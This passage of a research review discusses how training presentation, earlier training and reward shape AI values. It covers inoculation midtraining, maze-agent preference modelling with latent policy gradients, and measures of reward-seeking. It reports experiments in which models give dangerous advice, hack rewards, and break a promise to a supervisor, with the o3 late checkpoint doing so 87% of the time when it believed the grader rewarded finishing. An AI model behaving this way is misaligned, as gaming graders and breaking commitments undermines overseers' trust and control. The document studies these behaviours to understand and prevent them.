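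### A word with no earlier meaning

Another approach keeps the old association but confines it to a new context. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a token with no prior meaning to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter base model. They trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents in which the new token names a research mode where AI systems may behave badly, while the same systems behave well everywhere else. They mixed these documents with an equal amount of ordinary text.

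The team then used GRPO to reward the model for dangerous advice, with training prompts that put it in this mode. In tests without the token, misalignment stayed close to zero in all of these runs. Models trained with neither the documents nor an inoculation prompt gave misaligned answers almost every time. With ordinary inoculation prompting, misalignment spread beyond the training prompt in at least one run.

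The comparison most relevant to presentation kept the token in the training prompts but used earlier training documents to change its meaning. Some documents described the mode as making AI systems relate every question to baking or to the Golden Gate Bridge, and others described it as having no effect. After the same reinforcement, models trained on these documents often misbehaved without the token. The prompts and rewards were the same, so the meaning the model had learned for the token affected how far the misbehaviour spread.

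The protection also did not work consistently in a model with 30 billion parameters, and after supervised fine-tuning it was weaker with 1.8 billion tokens of documents than with 300 million. In the supervised experiments, the model gave dangerous advice 21% of the time under an ordinary prompt, but 51% of the time when the prompt mentioned "quarantine mode" and 43% when it mentioned "simulation mode", even though neither prompt contained the token. When reinforcement learning also rewarded the model for following formatting instructions, inoculation prompting worked better than the documents.

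### Further from the documents

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported tests with a longer training process. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, and another copy on the same number of documents about systems that behave badly. They trained a third copy on neither set. They then trained all three to reason, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering, without any safety training.

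On multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, the model trained on documents about good behaviour scored highest of the three and the model trained on documents about bad behaviour scored lowest, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the earlier study that supplied the documents. In most conversation tests, these two models scored about the same as each other, and at least as well as the model trained without the documents. On one benchmark, the model trained on documents about bad behaviour did better than the one trained on documents about good behaviour. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

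OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make the subject of AI misbehaviour more prominent to a model, and so help it learn good behaviour later. Each condition had only one training run, so some of the smaller reversals could also be due to chance.

These results don't contradict the cheese experiment, because the later training was different. The cheese conversations demonstrated preferences that the documents had explained, so the documents could help the model interpret the conversations. Mathematics and coding problems have little to do with whether an AI system deceives its overseers. The reward-hacking experiments are closer to the cheese experiment in this respect, because reinforcement taught the behaviour that the documents discussed.

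## Predicting a trained agent's values from its training

Rewards, encoding, algorithm, earlier training and chance can all affect what a trained agent does in a new situation. If their effects follow regular patterns, an experimenter could predict the agent's behaviour from a description of its training.

Here, an agent's values are the stable preferences it shows in situations that training did not cover. (The value of a state or action, by contrast, is an expected return.) A preference is stable if the agent makes the same choice when irrelevant details change, such as the layout of a maze. By this definition, the maze agent that chose the yellow gem in 89% of tests valued the gem more than the red line.

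The definition leaves out the cause of a preference. An agent that picks the gem because it can barely see the line counts as having the same preference as one that sees both clearly and picks the gem. The definition also leaves out a model's statements about itself. In the shipping experiment, the charter model still endorsed its charter after training on a few conflicting examples had led it to choose profit. Choices also depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A model that is honest only because it expects a grader to reward honesty acts like one that is honest regardless, until that expectation changes.

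### Preferences among coloured shapes

Brown and Young used PPO to train agents to find a coloured shape in random eight-by-eight mazes, then offered them pairs of other objects. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and every other step gave a reward of −0.1. Each goal was one of 12 objects, which combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring).

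Brown and Young trained one agent per object for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black goal, which gave 108 agents. Another 190 agents trained in mazes that also contained a distractor, a second object that gave no reward, for a total of 298. Brown and Young count 190 distinct training sequences. Each agent had a single seed, so this count probably includes only the sequences with distractors.

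The tests added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, the circle and the hollow diamond. This made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

Nothing in training required these choices to be consistent. An agent could have preferred red crosses to blue rings, blue rings to green circles, and green circles to red crosses. To test for consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a score like a chess player's Elo rating, where the difference between two scores sets the odds of choosing one object over the other. If an agent favours A over B by 3 to 1 and B over C by 3 to 1, the scores imply that it favours A over C by 9 to 1. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding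 near-ties, compared with 50% for guessing.

The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, but this does not show that they represented goals or made plans. A network that simply steered towards whatever its filters responded to most would also pass the test.

### Traces of earlier goals

Some features influenced the agents more than others. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. On average across the single-stage agents, the cross had the most influence and black, the colour of the walls, had the least.

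Agents often kept their preferences from the first stage after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still sought out blue objects and diamonds, though neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. Agents trained on more varied features also sought out more kinds of objects.

When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red highly but cared much less about crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order could therefore change the final preferences. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

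Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a bell that later accompanies the light. The model behind Brown and Young's predictions closely resembles a 1972 theory of this kind of learning.

### Latent policy gradients

Their method, latent policy gradients, simulates training with ten numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million weights. It represents an object by a list φ of ten features, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the rest. The ten numbers form a second list, *w*, and a matrix *S* sets how quickly the simulated agent learns about each feature and how learning about one affects another. The object's value is

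*v* = φ · *Sw*.

If the object is alone in the maze, the simulated agent reaches it with probability *p* = e^*v*/(1 + e^*v*). Training then raises the objective

*J* = *p* + τ*h*(*p*),  where *h*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).

The first term favours reaching the goal. The second favours some randomness, so that the simulated agent is not perfectly reliable. Each step changes *w* by

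(1 − τ*v*) *p*(1 − *p*) *S*ᵀφ,

which becomes zero when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. A second stage starts from the *w* that the first stage produced. If there is a distractor, the simulated agent chooses among the goal, the distractor and neither.

Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 settings to all 298 agents: the 55 adjustable entries of *S*, the constant τ, and a common starting value for *w*. The fitted τ is 0.698, so training stops when the goal's value is 1.43 and the simulated agent reaches the goal 81% of the time.

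Their fitted settings give the following values for an agent trained on a red cross.

| Object | Value before training | Value after training |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | −1.38 | 1.43 |
| Blue cross | −1.19 | 0.57 |
| Red diamond | −1.76 | −0.94 |

If this agent is offered a blue cross and a red diamond, it should reach the cross first 56% of the time, the diamond first 12%, and neither 32%.

The same settings reproduce blocking. If the simulated agent trains on a red diamond first, the value of a red cross rises from −1.38 to −0.04, because both objects are red. The second stage then raises that value by 1.47 instead of 2.82, so it adds about half as much to the value of the cross shape.

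Brown and Young compared the method with simpler or altered versions of it. The error in the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones exactly. They measured this error on training sequences left out of the fit, but measured accuracy on the data used for fitting.

| Method | Error | Preferred object predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
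| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 87.7% |
| Same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 87.1% |
| Same, with separate values for pairs of features | 0.164 | 85.6% |
| Same, with no influence between features | 0.179 | 84.2% |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 77.3% |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | Not applicable |

The error was almost the same on the data used for fitting (0.151), so overfitting is not a serious concern. Settings fitted only to single-stage agents also predicted two-stage agents far better than equal probabilities did, with an error of 0.185 against 0.378. Knowing the earlier goal greatly improved the predictions, although the order of the goals added little on average.

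Accuracy falls to 79.0% when Brown and Young exclude the episodes in which the agent reached neither object. This rescaling can't change which object the method favours, so the drop probably comes from pairs that the agent mostly ignored. Those pairs now count as clear preferences even if the agent reached one object in only 4% of episodes and the other in 2%.

The method needs many trained agents before it can predict a new agent's values. Brown and Young tested it with one algorithm, one network and one kind of maze. It also assumes that the value of a red cross is the sum of a value for red and a value for crosses, which may not hold for more complex goals.

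### Why shape won in these mazes

In the earlier colour-channel study, most agents trained on a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so colour seemed to matter more than shape. This is possibly because yellow fills two colour channels and red only one, so changing the colour removed part of what the agents had learned to find. Agents trained on a red line, which fills one channel like Brown and Young's red and blue goals, split about evenly between colour and shape.

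The background may matter too. The open squares in Brown and Young's mazes can't be black, since the walls and some of the goals are. If the squares are white, red objects and blue objects look equally dark in the green channel, so an agent that relies on that channel can tell them apart only by shape. In the earlier study, the backgrounds were black, and objects appeared as bright areas in the channels that made up their colour.

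The shapes also differ. A cross had far more influence than a diamond, and the agent trained on a red diamond behaved much like the earlier agents that followed colour. Brown and Young averaged over many pairs of objects, while the best-known earlier result came from a single pair. Both results can therefore be correct for their own mazes. Training Brown and Young's agents on yellow goals, with everything else unchanged, would show how much of the difference comes from the colour code.

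### Whether agents pursue reward

Every goal in these mazes earned the same reward, yet the agents learned to value different features. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a trained agent is not, in general, trying to get reward. A model can keep taking actions that earn high reward without reasoning about reward or having any concept of it, as *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the point.

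In a policy-gradient update, reward sets the size and direction of each change to the network, but it is not usually one of the network's inputs. An agent can therefore learn to approach crosses without representing that crosses earned points. On this account, predicting the agent's values requires knowing which tendencies were present for reward to strengthen, and these depend on the encoding and on earlier training.

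*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies a related idea from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, which links the change in a trait to its covariance with reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 50 are correct and earn reward. If 30 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones contain a joke, jokes appear in 40% of all answers but 60% of the rewarded ones. Training will tend to make jokes more common, even though they don't affect the score. If no answer contains a joke, training has no jokes to reinforce.

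So presenting the same rewards differently can affect a model's values. A new prompt can change which traits the model shows at the start of training, and how often those traits accompany success, even if every response still earns the same reward. Inoculation prompting may work partly this way.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The opposing argument is that enough varied training will produce a model that pursues reward. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores it, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Such a model could work out what the grader rewards from any wording of a task, so it would behave the same way when the same rewards were presented differently.

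*Physics of RL* explores this argument with a mathematical toy model. In the model, each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or relies on a local skill, such as a trick that works in one environment. Training strengthens whichever approach earns more reward, and each approach improves with use. In a single environment, training can favor reward-seeking because it starts out more effective or improves faster.

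What the model learns in one environment carries over to others. If reward-seeking has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills, adding environments makes it more likely to dominate. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes for reward-seeking to dominate, and this relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

The conclusion depends on those assumptions. The toy model also assumes that practice with local skills does not improve reward-seeking attempts, or the reverse, and that every attempt falls into exactly one category. In the discussion below the post, one reader objects that thinking about reward takes extra effort, so training would not favor it if it succeeds only by using the local skill. The reader adds that arithmetic also transfers well, so a strategy that works everywhere need not be about reward.

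Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework for measuring why traits spread during training, and tests it on language models. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. For example, if 1,000 updates are spread over ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets about 100 updates. If they are spread over 1,000 environments, the trick gets about one, while a strategy that works in all of them still gets 1,000.

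Reward-seeking is also harder to remove with more data than other unintended goals are. Placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun levels helped because it separated the coin from the end of the level, but no training environment can separate reward from whatever the grader rewards. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that correctly predicts its grader earns full reward, so training does not correct it.

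Even if a model seeks reward, presentation can matter, because the model has to find out what the grader rewards. In one example, the user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt mentions a grader that rewards even ones, and the model answers 4. Such a model's behaviour could change completely in response to a change of wording that would mean little to another model.

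Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motivations are at least as plausible as a desire for high reward in the current episode. Varied training might rule out many local tricks without determining which of these general motivations the agent learns.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To measure reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite claims. One set described a grader that rewards a certain coding style, such as a compact way of building lists, and developers or users who prefer the alternative. The other set reversed the preferences. The measure is

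grader gap = (rate of the style when the grader likes it and the other party doesn't) − (rate when the preferences are reversed).

The reversal matters because documents about a coding style might make that style more common regardless of who is said to like it. That effect would be the same in both copies, so it would cancel out.

They applied this test to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers.

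In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. Without any documents, it broke the promise about as often as in the first column, so the documents' main effect was to make it more honest when they stated that honesty was rewarded.

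*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, reports a check of the method on three models trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. Training gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards raised its gap from 33 to 86 points, but Kimi K2.5 changed much less after similar training.

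Reward-seeking grew with more training in these results, but it is unclear whether variety caused the growth because the team did not compare narrow and varied training of the same length. The effect may also be specific to some models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the test on public checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect.

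### Rewarding good behaviour

If reward only strengthens tendencies a model already has, rewarding good behaviour in a few areas might strengthen a general tendency to behave well. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) tested this. The researchers had a language model generate conversations that called for one of 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in areas such as health, law and engineering. They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared that model with one that received the same amount of ordinary training.

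The new model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. A model whose 5% covered only health improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. In coding tasks that could not be solved honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

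In one comparison, the researchers kept the conversations the same but changed what they rewarded. Rewarding the beneficial traits improved results on seven of ten evaluations, while rewarding general helpfulness produced no significant improvement on any. The topics and wording of the conversations were therefore not enough to cause the change, and a theory of values based only on how a task is presented could not explain this result.

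The improved model also refused more requests on the alignment evaluations, 23.9% compared with 13.2% for the other model. Refusals don't explain the whole gain, because the improved model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered.

A reward-seeking model could also have produced many of these scores by learning what graders of good behaviour like. Jagadeesh and colleagues partly address this with 16 evaluations based on real user data. The model improved on 14 of them, but the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points. Realistic prompts make it harder for a model to recognize a test, but they don't show what it would do if it believed a grader preferred something else. Giving both models the contrastive documents would test that directly. The error bars reflect variation between test questions rather than between training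 runs, so it is unclear how much the results depend on the seed.

### What a prediction needs

The existing methods use different parts of an agent's training history. *Beam Model Technical Report* makes the most extensive forecasts for language models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) method measures, before reinforcement, how much more reward a model earns when it shows a behaviour than when it doesn't. It then predicts how common the behaviour will become. For reward itself the rule is

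d*R*/d*t* = κησ,

where σ is the spread of rewards among responses to the same prompt and κη is a constant for the training method. After fitting that constant on one run, the developers predicted reward gains across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains. The same approach predicted whether certain kinds of misbehaviour would grow or shrink when the reward function changed.

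These forecasts cover behaviour that graders can already observe at the start of training. They don't cover a choice between two goals that have always coincided, because both goals earn the same reward. Latent policy gradients can predict such choices, but only for features whose influence the experimenter has already measured in other agents.

| Input | Latent policy gradients | Beam forecasts | *Physics of RL* |
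|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Which object is the goal | Measured rewards | Assumed rewards for each approach |
| Encoding | Only through the fitted *S* | Only through measurements before training | Not modelled |
| Learner | Only through the fitted settings | One fitted constant | Assumed learning speeds |
| Earlier training | The first goal | Only through measurements before training | Assumed starting frequency |
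| Order of stages | Yes | No | No, all environments train together |
| Seed | No | No | No |

An agent's values can also depend on how long it is trained. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes a grid-world agent looking for cheese, which was in the top-left corner in about a third of training episodes and in a random place in the rest. The agent first moved up and left at random, then headed for the top-left region and took the cheese if it was on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. Stopping training in the middle phase would produce an agent that valued the corner.

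None of these methods takes the encoding as a separate input, so none can predict the effect of changing only the encoding. Latent policy gradients could help measure that effect. In Brown and Young's fit, red and blue have nearly equal influence (4.5 and 4.8 on the method's scale), as expected if swapping two colour channels makes no difference. An experimenter could retrain the agents on images in another colour code and fit a new matrix *S*. If it differed from the old one by more than it does after a swap of channels, the difference would show how the encoding changes what agents learn to value. Because each fit combines results from many agents, this might need fewer runs per training goal than testing every preference separately.
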